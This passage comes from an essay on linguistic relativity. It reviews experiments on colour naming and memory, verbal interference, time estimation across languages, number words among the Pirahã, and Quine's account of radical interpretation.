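| Paler set | Communication accuracy | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On Brown and Lenneberg's own colours, agreement on names predicted recognition modestly when people had four colours to remember, and not at all when they had one. That makes sense if people fall back on names when they have too many colours to hold in mind as images. On the paler colours, agreement didn't predict recognition. Communication accuracy predicted it much better with both sets. Once Lantz and Stefflre controlled for communication accuracy, the best correlations for agreement and brevity fell to 0.06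 and 0.07.

Brown objected that communication accuracy depends on how well particular people describe things, and so reflects individuals rather than their language. Lucy and Shweder replied that Lantz and Stefflre had averaged over many individuals. A more serious worry is that the new measure resembles the memory test. In both, someone has to find the right colour among many others, and a colour surrounded by very similar ones will be hard to find from either a description or memory.

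### Zuni and Yucatec

Even if English speakers' memories follow English names, that doesn't show that speakers of another language remember differently. So Lenneberg and Roberts compared 24 students at Harvard and Radcliffe with 12 speakers of Zuni, a New Mexico language with no proven relatives.

Roberts had worked in the pueblo of Zuni since 1949 and did the fieldwork in 1953. He began by asking a few people for all the colour words they knew, without showing them any colours, and collected 52. Then he gave people a colour chart under a clear sheet and asked them to outline all the colours a given word covered and mark the most typical one with a cross. Lenneberg and Roberts preferred this to pointing at samples and asking for their names, because a researcher who picks the samples may decide in advance where the boundaries can fall. For the same reason, they recommended starting with at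 least 500 colours. A researcher who takes thirty "clear and definite" colours into the field has probably chosen the best examples of their own language's colour words.

Lenneberg and Roberts's list of Zuni words includes literal translations that Whorf might have used as evidence, such as "like a bumble bee" for a dark yellow and "like a mean deer" for a dark grey. They compared the areas that people had drawn, and inferred nothing from the translations about how the Zuni see the world.

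Most English colour categories had a Zuni equivalent. The main exception was yellow and orange, which English speakers distinguish sharply but Zuni speakers who knew no English put in a single category. In the recognition test, the Americans did best on typical yellow and typical orange, while none of the Zuni speakers who knew no English recognised either colour correctly.

That is what the hypothesis predicts, and Lenneberg and Roberts called it "truly amazing". But only four of the twelve Zuni speakers knew no English, and all four were very old. Lenneberg and Roberts admitted that they could not properly compare these four with a group of students. Many of the Zuni participants were also nervous about the strange test, and some people in the pueblo suspected investigators of wanting to buy or steal religious secrets. Age, nervousness or suspicion might lower someone's score, though they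 would not obviously make yellow and orange harder than other colours. Still, four people are too few to establish that yellow and orange were harder. The eight bilingual speakers lived in the same pueblo but also knew English, so their recognition scores might have helped to separate the effects of language from those of way of life. Lenneberg and Roberts did not report those scores.

These Zuni speakers did have a way to express the difference, since one of the 52 words on the list means "like the orange". The monolingual speakers lacked a separate category in general use, but it doesn't follow that they could not have described the colour if they had needed to.

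In 1966, Stefflre, Castillo Vales and Morley ran a larger comparison, testing speakers of Spanish and Yucatec Maya in Mexico with the paler colours. Within each language, people were better at remembering the colours that its speakers were better at describing to each other. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish, and it was statistically significant for Yucatec too. Between the two languages, there was almost no correlation in how well speakers remembered each colour (0.06) or how well they communicated it (0.11). This supports Lenneberg's hypothesis much better than the Zuni test does, because the colours that were easier to describe and remember differed from one language to the other.

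### Does eyesight explain both?

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that although languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have, the best examples of those terms are similar across languages. For instance, the best red for an English speaker is close to the best red for speakers of other languages. Berlin and Kay called such colours *focal*.

The psychologist Eleanor Heider saw that this could reverse Brown and Lenneberg's explanation. Perhaps human eyesight makes focal colours stand out, so that languages give them short names and people remember them well. Naming and memory would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. She found that 23 people, each a speaker of a different language, gave focal colours shorter names than other colours and named them faster. In 1972 she reported a memory test with Americans and with the Dani of New Guinea, whose language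 has only two basic colour terms, roughly "dark" and "light". Participants saw a colour, waited thirty seconds and looked for it among 160 colours.

The Americans recognised about 66% of the focal colours and 36% of the others. The Dani did much worse, but they too recognised more of the focal colours, 26% against 7%. Since the Dani have no basic terms for red or yellow, Heider concluded that the advantage came from perception. She also pointed out that the colours in the Yucatec and Spanish study were all pale, so the study had not tested focal colours.

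This persuaded many people, including Brown. In 1976 he wrote that research on colour had moved from extreme relativism to "an extreme cultural universality".

### The retest

Lucy and Shweder suspected a flaw in Heider's chart. They gave 18 students the same colours to find, but left the sample in view so nobody had to remember it. The students still found 78% of the focal colours but only 65% of the others, because the focal colours were easier to tell from their neighbours on the chart.

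Lucy and Shweder then removed colours that people had often picked by mistake and shuffled the rest. The first new chart still favoured focal colours, so they removed more, until 120 colours remained and focal and other colours did not differ significantly in matching. When 24 students took Heider's 30-second memory test with this chart, they recognised 63% of the focal colours and 54% of the others, not a significant difference. After 30 minutes the figures were 58% and 42%, and the advantage was significant in one analysis of the scores but not in another.

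Communication accuracy predicted memory better. Lucy and Shweder had 22 pairs of people describe and find the colours on the new chart, and their success correlated between 0.54 and 0.58 with how well the other students had remembered the same colours. Some colours might just be harder to find, so they controlled for how well people could match each colour with the sample in view, and the correlations hardly changed. But when they controlled for communication accuracy, whether a colour was focal predicted almost nothing about how well it was remembered.

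One of the best-remembered colours was a pale one that people called "flesh" or "peach", names that Americans knew from crayons. It was not focal, but few other colours on the chart fitted those names. Typical pink was focal, and most people agreed on its name, yet it came second from last in the thirty-second test because too many other colours on the chart could also be called pink.

Those two colours help explain why agreement on a name had no positive relation with memory in Lucy and Shweder's data (the correlations were −0.20 and −0.12). Memory depended instead on whether the description picked out one colour from the others available. So the retest supports Brown and Lenneberg's general idea that language helps people remember colours, but it doesn't support the measure they had used.

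Lucy and Shweder also asked the students how they had remembered the colours. Most had used a colour word and added details, or had thought of a familiar object, such as a mother's lipstick. People who forgot the word after half an hour stared helplessly at the chart. These reports make it more plausible that language helped the students remember, but they are also statements that someone has to interpret and decide whether to trust.

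The retest does not settle what happened among the Dani, because it tested only students in the United States. The Dani were three and a half times as successful with focal colours as with the others, whereas the students who had the sample in view were only about 1.2 times as successful. An unfair chart may matter much more to people whose memory of a colour is hazy, but nobody can tell that from the students' scores. Lucy and Shweder's stronger point against Heider is that people with two basic colour terms can still describe colours in more than two ways. English speakers say "salmon", "lemon" and "like an apple", none of which is a basic term. Heider never measured how well the Dani could describe colours to each other, so she could not show that language had nothing to do with what they remembered.

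### Where the question stands

In the late 1990s Debi Roberson and colleagues tested speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Berinmo does not distinguish green from blue as English does, but it has a boundary elsewhere, between *nol* and *wor*. Gibson reports in *Color language*, a set of lecture notes from 2017, that Berinmo and English speakers each found it harder to learn to sort colours by a contrast that their own language did not make.

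Each group did worse on the other's contrast, which avoids the main weakness of the Zuni study. We can't explain this result by Berinmo speakers' unfamiliarity with tests, which would have made them do worse on everything, or by one contrast being hard for anyone to see, which would have made both groups struggle with it. But people may have sorted the colours by silently naming them, in which case the experiment shows that names are useful for sorting, not that the colours look different.

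Other evidence also links the effects to the use of words. The review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* concludes that having a name for a colour influences how people process it mentally, and that the influence depends on whether they are coding the colour in words. Gibson similarly thinks that language has no large effect on colour perception but helps people with difficult tasks, and that people can represent colours nonverbally when words are unavailable.

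There is some evidence that categories affect memory even when people are not trying to name anything. Kelly and Heit (2014), in *Representational shifts made visible*, showed 205 people patches of colour and tested their memory of the hues after half a second or five seconds. The remembered hue shifted away from the most typical example of its category, even when people had been rating how much they liked the colour. But the experiments were not designed to show whether those categories come from language or from eyesight.

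Berlin and Kay's claim has also survived in a weaker form. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) had a computer divide the visible colours into groups, so that colours looked as similar as possible within each group and as different as possible between groups. Gibson shows that the results closely resemble the naming systems of several unrelated languages, though others, such as Cree in Canada and Karajá in Brazil, fit less well. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) describes recent models in which people widely agree on the best examples of colours, while the boundaries are flexible and depend partly on language and culture. If these models are correct, Heider and Roberson could both be right about a good deal, because Heider tested people on best examples and Roberson tested them on boundaries. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) adds that naming systems often leave parts of the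 colour range without a dominant name. Lee, Vazirian and colleagues (2024) note that researchers still disagree about how much is universal.

### Is colour the researcher's own category?

Lucy objects that researchers who start from a topic such as colour describe it in their own terms. His objection applies to this whole line of research, including the parts that support his side. Researchers who ask how other languages divide up colour assume that those languages treat it as a domain. Some languages have no colour terms, and others use theirs quite differently. Researchers often misanalyse these languages or leave them out. The rest end up ranked by how finely they divide the colour chart, with languages like English at the top. *A Retrospective Survey* (2009) makes a similar complaint about Berlin and Kay, arguing that the idea of colour as separate from the things that have it is largely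 Western.

The Zuni list gives Lucy some support. When Roberts asked for colour words, people gave him words for "spotted", for corn with mixed black, white and grey kernels, and for the mixed grey of a cottontail rabbit's fur. Lenneberg and Roberts recorded these words but then used a chart of evenly coloured squares, which could not show what was distinctive about them. Researchers would have had the same difficulty with the Hanunóo colour words that depend on whether a thing is wet or dry.

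The simplicity criterion makes this worse, since it favours whatever researchers already know how to measure. According to Lucy's *Language Diversity and Thought* (1992), most psycholinguistic studies of language and thought were about how easily words name things, and most of those were about colour. Whorf was mainly interested in grammar. As Lucy says, colour words are not central to the structure of any language, so an experiment on them could fail completely and we would still learn little about Whorf's claims.

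Lenneberg and Roberts had anticipated part of this objection. They asked whether hue, brightness and saturation might be bound to one culture, left the question open, and said that there was nothing "natural, logical, or necessary" about them. They needed only a convenient way to measure colours. I can measure two farmers' fields in metres and find that they differ in length, even if the farmers measure them by how long they take to plough. Similarly, the Munsell chart showed that Zuni speakers grouped yellow and orange together, which no one would have expected from English categories.

 

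A measure borrowed from another language can miss a lot, as it missed the rabbit's fur. It is less likely to produce a pattern like Roberson's, in which each group has trouble with the contrast that only the other group's language makes. Half of that experiment also depended on a Berinmo boundary that could not have come from English.

Lucy allows that research on a chosen domain can be done well, and singles out Stephen Levinson's work on space. Speakers of modern European languages usually say that a man is to the left of a tree, while speakers of Guugu Yiimithirr, an Australian language, say that he is to the east of it. Levinson's group studied in detail how people talk about space in each language before testing its speakers, and did not rank the languages. On many nonlinguistic tasks, people responded in ways that matched how they talk. Lucy still objects that this research describes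 habits of usage rather than grammar, since speakers of one language may describe space in several ways.

Lucy prefers to start from a grammatical difference and work out what it might lead speakers to notice, as he did with Yucatec. This makes the comparison less likely to be based on English categories. But to test his prediction he still had to choose objects and classify them by shape and material, and a critic could ask the same questions about those categories that Lucy asks about colour.

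## Can an experiment keep language out, and does it then need no interpretation?

In Lucy's comb test, a Yucatec speaker who points at a plastic comb answers without speaking, but may have chosen the comb by silently thinking of a word for plastic. If so, the test shows how people use their language to solve a puzzle, and a critic could fairly ask whether English and Yucatec speakers would still differ if they couldn't use language.

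The comb test has no right answer, either. A person who has to say which of two combs is more like a third must guess what kind of likeness the researcher means. Lucy varied his instructions to answer the objection that their wording had produced the difference between his twelve English and twelve Yucatec speakers. This guards against a phrase that happens to suggest material in one language and shape in the other. But whatever the wording, people must still judge likeness, and if they have nothing else to go on, they may sensibly group things as their language does.

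Pinker made a similar complaint about studies of colour. He imagined someone who has to pair up two of three very similar colour chips without knowing what the researcher wants, and who finally decides that two are probably "green" and the other "blue". Kay and Kempton found in 1984 that English speakers do something like this. Their participants saw three chips from near the border between green and blue and picked the one least like the others, as Winawer and Witthoft (2020) describe in *Effects of Color Terms on Color Perception and Cognition*. English speakers exaggerated the differences across the border, but speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico with one word for both colours, did not. Kay and Kempton then let people compare only two chips at a time. The middle chip looked greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other, so no single name suited it in both comparisons,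 and English speakers now chose as the Tarahumara speakers did.

The English speakers apparently used the names to settle a hard choice, and stopped when the names no longer helped. Nothing in the result suggests that the chips looked different to the two groups.

### Keeping inner speech busy

Researchers can also use *verbal interference* to find out whether people are relying on words. People do a second task that occupies their inner speech, so that they cannot silently name what they see. Any second task may distract them, so researchers compare the verbal task with an equally hard one that involves no words.

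*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) applied this to *goluboy* and *siniy*, the Russian words for lighter and darker blue. The researchers showed Russian and English speakers in Boston three blue squares at a time, one above the other two, and asked which of the lower squares exactly matched the top one. Unlike Lucy's question, this one has a right answer. The squares stayed in view, so nobody had to remember them. The researchers measured reaction times, which people seldom adjust on purpose.

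In one round people only compared colours. In another they silently repeated an eight-digit number while comparing them, and in a third they kept in mind a pattern of black squares on a grid. Afterwards everyone sorted the twenty blues into *goluboy* and *siniy*, or into "light blue" and "dark blue", so that the researchers knew where each person drew the boundary. The analysis covered 21 speakers of each language. This table shows how much faster they were, in milliseconds, when the two lower squares fell on different sides of their boundary, or when one lay on it, for the harder comparisons between very similar blues:

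| Speakers | Colours only | Remembering a pattern | Repeating digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 124 | 109 | −64 |
| English | 14 | 11 | 3 |

Russian speakers were faster on pairs that straddled the boundary, unless they were repeating digits. Repeating digits slowed them by 161 milliseconds on those pairs and hardly changed their speed on others, as though they had lost help they normally had. English speakers put the line between light and dark blue in almost exactly the same place, so they could make the distinction, but it did not speed them up.

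Verbal interference can work even if people did not name the colours deliberately. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that words may come to mind spontaneously and influence a person who has no strategy.

The same finding limits what the study shows about thought. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened people's eyesight around the boundary, a string of digits should not have removed the advantage within minutes. Reviewing such studies in 2020, Winawer and Witthoft thought that the effect of verbal interference more likely reflects the use of names in decisions, strategy and memory than a change in perception. A critic might conclude that the experiment only detected people using language. Winawer and colleagues reasonably answer that people normally have their language available when they look at things. An experimenter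 who blocks it learns what people can do without words, which may not be what they usually do.

When Russian speakers only had to compare similar blues, they were right 93% of the time within a category but 87% of the time across the boundary, so they may have been quicker across the boundary partly because they were less careful. Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and concluded that this could not explain the main result.

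A verbal interference task can also fail to keep language out. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, asked people to follow coloured objects while they held either eight digits or a list of colour words in memory. Remembering colour words reduced the effect of colour categories on tracking, but remembering digits did not. A researcher who had used only digits might have concluded that language played no part.

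### Russian blues again

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, tried and failed to replicate the Russian advantage. Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers at a Scottish university with 18 other students, and presented each pair of colours forty times, compared with four in the earlier study. The second tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow, who took an estimated 567 milliseconds on average for pairs at the boundary and 568 for all pairs together.

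They suspect that the earlier result came from the colours themselves. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and in their first experiment people responded to them more slowly. The Russian speakers in Boston were slow overall, so they may have been especially slow with dark pairs. That would have raised their average for pairs within a category and made the boundary pairs look fast by comparison.

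This explanation doesn't easily account for why repeating digits slowed people on boundary pairs, since the dark blues were equally dark with or without that task. Martinovic and colleagues did not include a second task, so their experiments cannot show what effect the digits would have had. They also used only 15 of the original 20 blues in the first experiment and darker versions in the second, and they discarded responses slower than 1.5 seconds, where the original limit was 3 seconds. In Boston the Russian speakers had averaged well over a second on similar blues, so the stricter limit might have removed many of the slow responses in which names had time to have an effect. But keeping the slow responses changed the result in only one of their alternative analyses.

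Their test may not have been very sensitive, because it did not clearly show an effect even at the boundary between *goluboy* and green. Responses were faster there, but in the detailed analysis they attributed this to slow responses to the bluer pairs. They did find that the two Russian blues are distinct categories in naming, since Russian speakers switched from one name to the other more sharply than the comparison group switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". It is now uncertain whether these categories help speakers tell colours apart faster, and settling that would take a larger study with the original colours and both second tasks.

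### Nine durations and nine lengths

Whorf was more interested in time than in colour, and Casasanto and his collaborators devised a test involving time that deals with silent naming in another way. English speakers usually describe duration in terms of length, as in "a long night". Greek speakers tend to use size or amount, as in the equivalent of "a big night" or "much time". Casasanto, Fotakopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *The long and small of it*, checked this by asking 85 people to describe differences in duration between tones or dots. English speakers used length words in 85% of their answers. Greek speakers used length words in 11% of theirs, and words for size or amount in 50%.

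In the main test, people watched a line grow across a screen and disappear. They then clicked a mouse, waited as long as they thought the line had lasted, and clicked again. The length of the line was irrelevant to the task. Other people did the same with a drawing of a container that gradually filled up. If people think about time as they talk about it, long lines should mislead English speakers most, and full containers should mislead Greek speakers most.

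The lines lasted between one and five seconds, in nine steps, and grew to nine different lengths. Every duration appeared equally often with every length. Casasanto argues that this rules out one kind of silent naming as the cause of any error. Suppose that a person silently labels each duration "short" or "long" and reproduces it from the label. The short lines include as many long durations as the long lines do, so the labels cannot make long lines seem to last longer on average. Here is a smaller version with invented figures, where naming a line's length shifts the estimate of its time by 0.2 seconds:

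| Line | Time on screen | Estimate after naming the time | Estimate after naming the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pixels | 2 seconds | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 200 pixels | 4 seconds | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 400 pixels | 2 seconds | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 pixels | 4 seconds | 4.0 | 4.2 |

If speakers name the time, their estimates average 3.0 seconds for both line lengths. If they name the length, their estimates average 2.8 seconds for short lines and 3.2 for long ones, which is the predicted error. An English speaker could easily do this by accident, by thinking "long" about the line and then remembering "long" when clicking. The crossed design therefore rules out names for the time as the source of the error, but not names for the length, so Casasanto and colleagues used verbal interference to test for those.

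### What the lines and containers showed

Casasanto and colleagues measured how much people's estimates of time rose with the length of the line or the fullness of the container. These figures are in milliseconds for every extra 100 pixels:

| Participants | Lines | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 156 | 54 |
| Greek speakers | 60 | 116 |
| English speakers repeating letters aloud | 227 | – |
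| English speakers after practising "more" and "less" | – | 118 |
| English speakers after practising "longer" and "shorter" | – | 4 |

The first two rows show the predicted pattern. As in Roberson's Berinmo study, the harder task differed between the two groups, so unfamiliarity with tests can't explain the result. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate at judging time. In a further test, vertical lines did not produce the pattern, so it does not seem to arise because lines grow sideways and containers fill upwards.

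The evidence is still weaker than the pattern suggests. Lines misled English speakers significantly more than Greek speakers, but the difference between the groups on containers was not significant on its own, even with 70 English speakers in that analysis. A 2004 report of the work had already included 72 of the 145 participants, so the 2026 paper is not an independent replication.

The third row comes from 20 English speakers who recited a string of letters throughout. Length misled them at least as much as before, so they were probably not relying on silent words. But Casasanto and colleagues ran this test only on English speakers and only with lines. Infants who know no words already link greater length with greater duration, as Casasanto notes, so the English speakers might have made the same error whatever language they had grown up with. Showing that the *difference* between languages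 survives verbal interference would require testing Greek speakers in the same way.

Bylund and Athanasopoulos, in *The Whorfian time warp*, give a reason to doubt that it would. They used the same lines and containers with speakers of Swedish, which favours length words for time, and Spanish, which favours amount words. Before each trial, a symbol and a word told people whether to reproduce the time or the distance. For medium-sized stimuli, the two groups differed as predicted. When they tested new participants with the symbols but without the words, the difference between the languages disappeared.

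In Bylund and Athanasopoulos's third experiment, Swedish–Spanish bilinguals took the test once with prompts in each language, and their errors changed to match the language of the prompt. The same people produced both patterns, so upbringing can't explain the change. The prompts contained only ordinary words such as *duración* and *tid*, not the expressions for time that differ between the two languages. The researchers think these words brought related knowledge to mind, including each language's usual ways of talking about time.

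Casasanto and colleagues cite this study as extending their findings, and it does confirm that the habits of a language can affect estimates of time. But they claim that the effect persists when people are not using language, and the second Swedish and Spanish experiment counts against that, although it had only about 18 speakers of each language in each condition and could have missed a weaker effect. Bylund and Athanasopoulos say that the English and Greek speakers in the earlier tests were given verbal cues too, whereas Casasanto and colleagues mention only an hourglass and a cross in their 2026 paper. If the earlier participants did see words, the two sets of results would be consistent, and language would affect estimates of time mainly when something has just brought it to mind.

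### Teaching people to talk differently

Researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up speaking Greek, so a difference between Greek and English speakers could always reflect something other than language. Casasanto and colleagues therefore also changed how people talked. They randomly assigned Stanford students to fill in 192 sentences with either "more" and "less" or "longer" and "shorter". The first group had to write, for instance, that a sneeze is "less" than a vacation. After about twenty minutes of this, everyone did the container test.

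The last two rows of the table show that full containers misled the "more" group about as much as they had misled Greek speakers, and hardly misled the other group. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is hard to explain this difference by anything except the sentences. This result is the best evidence in this line of research that ways of talking can affect performance on a nonverbal task.

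It is less clear how they caused it. The gap was partly due to the "longer" group falling below the ordinary English level of 54, and the "more" group's rise above that level was not quite statistically significant. These students did not recite letters during the test, so after twenty minutes of writing "more" they may have kept thinking "more" as they watched the containers fill. The experiment shows that practice with words can have this effect for a short time, but not whether a lifetime of speaking Greek works in the same way.

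Casasanto describes parallel studies of musical pitch, which Dutch speakers call "high" or "low" and Farsi speakers call "thin" or "thick". People heard a tone while looking at a line, then tried to sing or otherwise reproduce the tone. The height of the line influenced Dutch speakers more, and its thickness influenced Farsi speakers more. After half an hour or less of practice in calling tones thick or thin, Dutch speakers responded to thickness much as Farsi speakers did. Verbal interference did not change the effect of height on Dutch speakers, but again only one group took that test.

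Language evidently doesn't create these links from nothing. Four-month-old infants respond to pitch's links with both height and thickness. According to the review *The unity of sense and mind*, the Kreung of Cambodia also associate pitch with height, although their language has no spatial words for pitch. Casasanto proposes that everyone starts with several such associations, and that each use of a phrase like "a long meeting" strengthens one and weakens those that compete with it. This claim is much more modest than Whorf's account of the Hopi, and much easier to test.

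### Counting without number words

Number seems to offer a simpler test, because an exact quantity is the same for everyone. The Pirahã of the Amazon have three words for quantity, which mean roughly "about one", "a couple" and "lots". De Cruz, in *Is linguistic determinism an empirically testable hypothesis?*, reports how two research teams interpreted them.

In a study published in 2004, Peter Gordon put nuts into a can in front of Pirahã volunteers, then took them out one at a time, asking after each whether any were left. With more than four nuts, people did no better than chance. In another task, he hid a sweet in a box with fish painted on the lid, and people later had to pick it out from a box with a different number of fish. They could tell two fish from three but could not tell larger numbers apart. Gordon called the study "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism",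 the view that language fixes what people can think.

Michael Frank and colleagues tested the Pirahã again in 2008 and found that they could match large sets of objects exactly by pairing them off one by one. Someone who can do this has some grasp of exact quantity, whether or not they have a word for it. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a tool that helps people who already have this grasp keep track of quantities over time and from place to place.

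Both teams used nonverbal responses, and neither team's reasoning was circular. They disagreed about what a wrong answer meant. A person who thinks the can is empty when it still holds a nut may have no idea of exactly six, or may have the idea and lose count. Frank's result favours the second explanation, because people did well when they could pair things off.

Brian Butterworth and Robert Reeve suggested a third explanation, that the Pirahã had not understood what Gordon wanted. When the Pirahã had to draw as many lines as he did, they were accurate up to three or four, much worse at five and six, and then fairly accurate again with larger numbers. Someone who cannot represent exact quantities should not improve as the quantities grow. The Pirahã may have judged small numbers at a glance, been confused when that stopped working, and only then realised that they could copy the lines one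 for one. Butterworth and Reeve also tested Australian Aboriginal children who spoke only Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages with few counting words. On similar tasks, these children did as well as children from the same communities who spoke English.

### De Cruz's doubt

De Cruz doubts that researchers can separate language from everything that comes with it. The Pirahã have no names for individual fingers, do not count with their fingers, and have had little use for money. A society without trade may need neither number words nor exact counting, in which case its way of life would explain both the missing words and the poor counting, rather than one causing the other.

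In the 1980s, older speakers of Martu Wangka, an Australian language, used *marakuju* to mean "about a hand", or roughly five. Younger speakers, who traded and gambled with money, used it to mean exactly five. The word stayed the same while its meaning and people's habits changed together. An experimenter who classified languages by their lists of number words would have recorded no change, and so would have needed someone to interpret the word before the experiment could begin.

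One way to test the effect of lacking number words is to stop English speakers from counting. De Cruz reports that American students who could not count silently still did better than the Pirahã on most tasks, which suggests that words are not the whole explanation. The study she cites evidently treats the resemblance as more important, since its subtitle is *English-speakers match like Pirahã when you don't let them count*. The students had also spent years using exact numbers at school, and were prevented from counting for only a few minutes.

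She finds the same problem in studies of children. In one experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, a toy duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a toy truck did the same from the other side. When the screen dropped to reveal only one toy, most twelve-month-olds looked for longer than when they saw two, as if surprised, but ten-month-olds did not. Children begin to understand nouns at about this age, and infants who knew the words "duck" and "truck" were more likely to look longer at the single toy. Ten-month-olds also did so if an adult named the toys.

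Infants may not need nouns to think of a duck and a truck as different things. Rhesus monkeys pass a version of the test with a carrot and a squash, and ten-month-olds pass without any naming when the objects are a human-like and an animal-like puppet. De Cruz suggests that names may have helped infants only by making them pay attention. Connections in the brain's visual areas also multiply quickly at around twelve months, so children might learn nouns and get better at telling objects apart at the same age for separate reasons.

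De Cruz's examples show that comparing cultures or ages rarely isolates language, but they don't show that isolating it is impossible. Casasanto's students completed sentences assigned at random, so the groups did not differ systematically in culture or maturity. De Cruz also argues more generally that if language depends on concepts that exist without it, the claim that language influences thought is close to a tautology. This doesn't follow, because written arithmetic depends on an ability to count and still lets people do sums they could not do in their heads.

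### Looking times and false beliefs

Studies of false belief bear more directly on the inference from words to beliefs. In the usual verbal test, a child watches a character put a toy in one place and leave the room. Someone then moves the toy, and the researcher asks the child where the character will look for it. Children younger than about four generally name the place where the toy is now, and psychologists long took this to mean that children this young do not understand that people can have false beliefs.

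In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon acted out a similar story for fifteen-month-olds without asking them any questions. The infants looked longer when an adult reached for the toy's real location, although she had not seen it move there. Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the infants had expected her to act on her false belief.

Looking needs interpretation too, so a looking test doesn't automatically overrule a verbal one. The verbal test may have been misleading, since a three-year-old who answers with the toy's real location could be trying to be helpful. But an infant with no idea of belief might look longer because the scene breaks a simple rule, such as that people search where they last saw a thing, or because the scene is less familiar. Several laboratories have since failed to reproduce results from looking tests of this kind, so it is also uncertain how often infants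 show this pattern.

### What the experimenter still has to interpret

Experiments escape the circularity that Lenneberg complained of. Winawer and colleagues started from two Russian words, but the response times they measured could have proved them wrong, and Martinovic and colleagues later timed other Russian speakers and found no advantage.

Someone still has to choose the task, and that choice can determine the result. Two-year-olds who see a toy hidden in a plain rectangular room, and then lose their bearings, search the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often, even if one wall is a different colour. Older children use the colour, and those who use the words "left" and "right" correctly do it best. Researchers took this as strong evidence that language lets people combine the shape of the room with the colour of the wall. But when another team hid toys in a park,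 two-year-olds used trees and shrubs to find them. De Cruz reasonably asks why a child should need language to do this in a room but not outdoors.

Participants also have to understand the task as the researcher does. Casasanto recalls Alfred Bloom's 1981 claim that Chinese speakers reason less well about what would have happened if things had been different, because Chinese has no special verb form for it. Bloom gave a story to English speakers in English and to Chinese speakers in Chinese, and the Chinese speakers misunderstood it badly. Terry Au, a psychologist and native speaker of Chinese, found the Chinese version unidiomatic. She wrote new stories, and the difference disappeared. Only someone who knew how Chinese speakers would read the story could see that the experiment had measured the quality of the translation. Tasks that use growing lines and mouse clicks reduce this danger,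 but someone still has to tell participants what to do with the mouse.

Even when a task is well chosen and everyone understands it, the researcher must still say what state of mind produced the response. Lucy's Yucatec speakers preferred to match objects by material, but that preference is not a belief, and it doesn't mean they couldn't see shape. Japanese, like Yucatec, uses classifying words in counting, yet Japanese toddlers distinguish objects from substances just as well as English-speaking toddlers do.

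The growing lines raise the same difficulty. In the 2026 study, length distorted people's estimates of time, but not the reverse. Casasanto and colleagues take this one-sidedness as a sign that people think of time through metaphors of space. Cai and Connell (2015) suspected that people simply judge length more precisely when they can see it, and that the more precise judgement influences the less precise one. When people felt sticks they could not see while listening to a note, the note's duration affected their judgements of length, but length did not affect their judgements of duration. When they could see the sticks as well as touch them, length and duration influenced each other about equally.

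This undermines the metaphor as an explanation of the one-sidedness. But it does not explain why Greek and English speakers erred differently on the same screens, so language may still contribute to that difference. Cai and Connell could test the metaphor only because they had thought of another way to interpret the same errors. Researchers can in this way rule out explanations one at a time, though some philosophers doubt that even all the possible evidence would leave only one explanation.

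## Can interpretation be given rules that make it sound?

The best known of these doubters, the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, imagined in *Word and Object* (1960) a linguist who sets out to translate the language of people whom no outsider has met, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help. Later philosophers widened the task into *radical interpretation*, working out a speaker's language and beliefs together with no prior knowledge of either. Real linguists can nearly always find someone who knows a neighbouring language, but Quine's linguist can't take any translation for granted and has to say what each one is based on. Whorf skipped that step when he inferred a way of thinking from his Apache gloss.

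### From "Gavagai" to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening for more examples is a weak test of the guess. Suppose the language has short sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People who volunteer a remark choose one of the three, so a linguist who only listens will never learn that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether people assent or dissent.

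That requires knowing which answer means "yes". In Quine's example, people reply either "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist repeats people's own statements back to them, and if they mostly answer "Evet", it probably means "yes", because people usually agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also reply "Evet" or "Yok" to people's remarks and see which answer they take more calmly. If later translations go badly, the linguist can swap the two.

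The linguist also needs to know that the rabbit caused the answer. Someone who believes that a neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever animals are in view. But if a person answers "Yok" to "Gavagai?", then sees a rabbit and changes the answer to "Evet", the rabbit evidently made the difference. This is a small experiment in which one condition changes and the rest stay the same, although the response is verbal. So interpretation as Quine describes it involves something close to Lenneberg's kind of test from the start.

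Quine thinks the linguist can translate sentences like "Gavagai", which people judge by what is in front of them, with only the ordinary uncertainty of generalising from samples. The same goes for a few logical words. A word means "not" if adding it turns short sentences that people accept into ones they reject, and vice versa. A word that joins two sentences means "and" if people accept the result exactly when they accept both parts, and "or" if they reject it exactly when they reject both. The test sentences must be short because people lose track of long ones.

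Most sentences concern things that the linguist cannot produce on demand, such as the distant past or what is fair. To translate them, the linguist cuts people's speech into recurring pieces, guesses an English equivalent for each, and adds rules of grammar. Quine calls these guesses "analytical hypotheses". The hypotheses should agree with the results so far, but they go far beyond those results because together they supply an English translation for every possible sentence in the language.

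### What the rabbit leaves open

Suppose people assent to "Gavagai?" exactly when an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". Quine argues that this doesn't establish that "gavagai" is their word for rabbits. The word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to attached parts of a rabbit, or to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of it.

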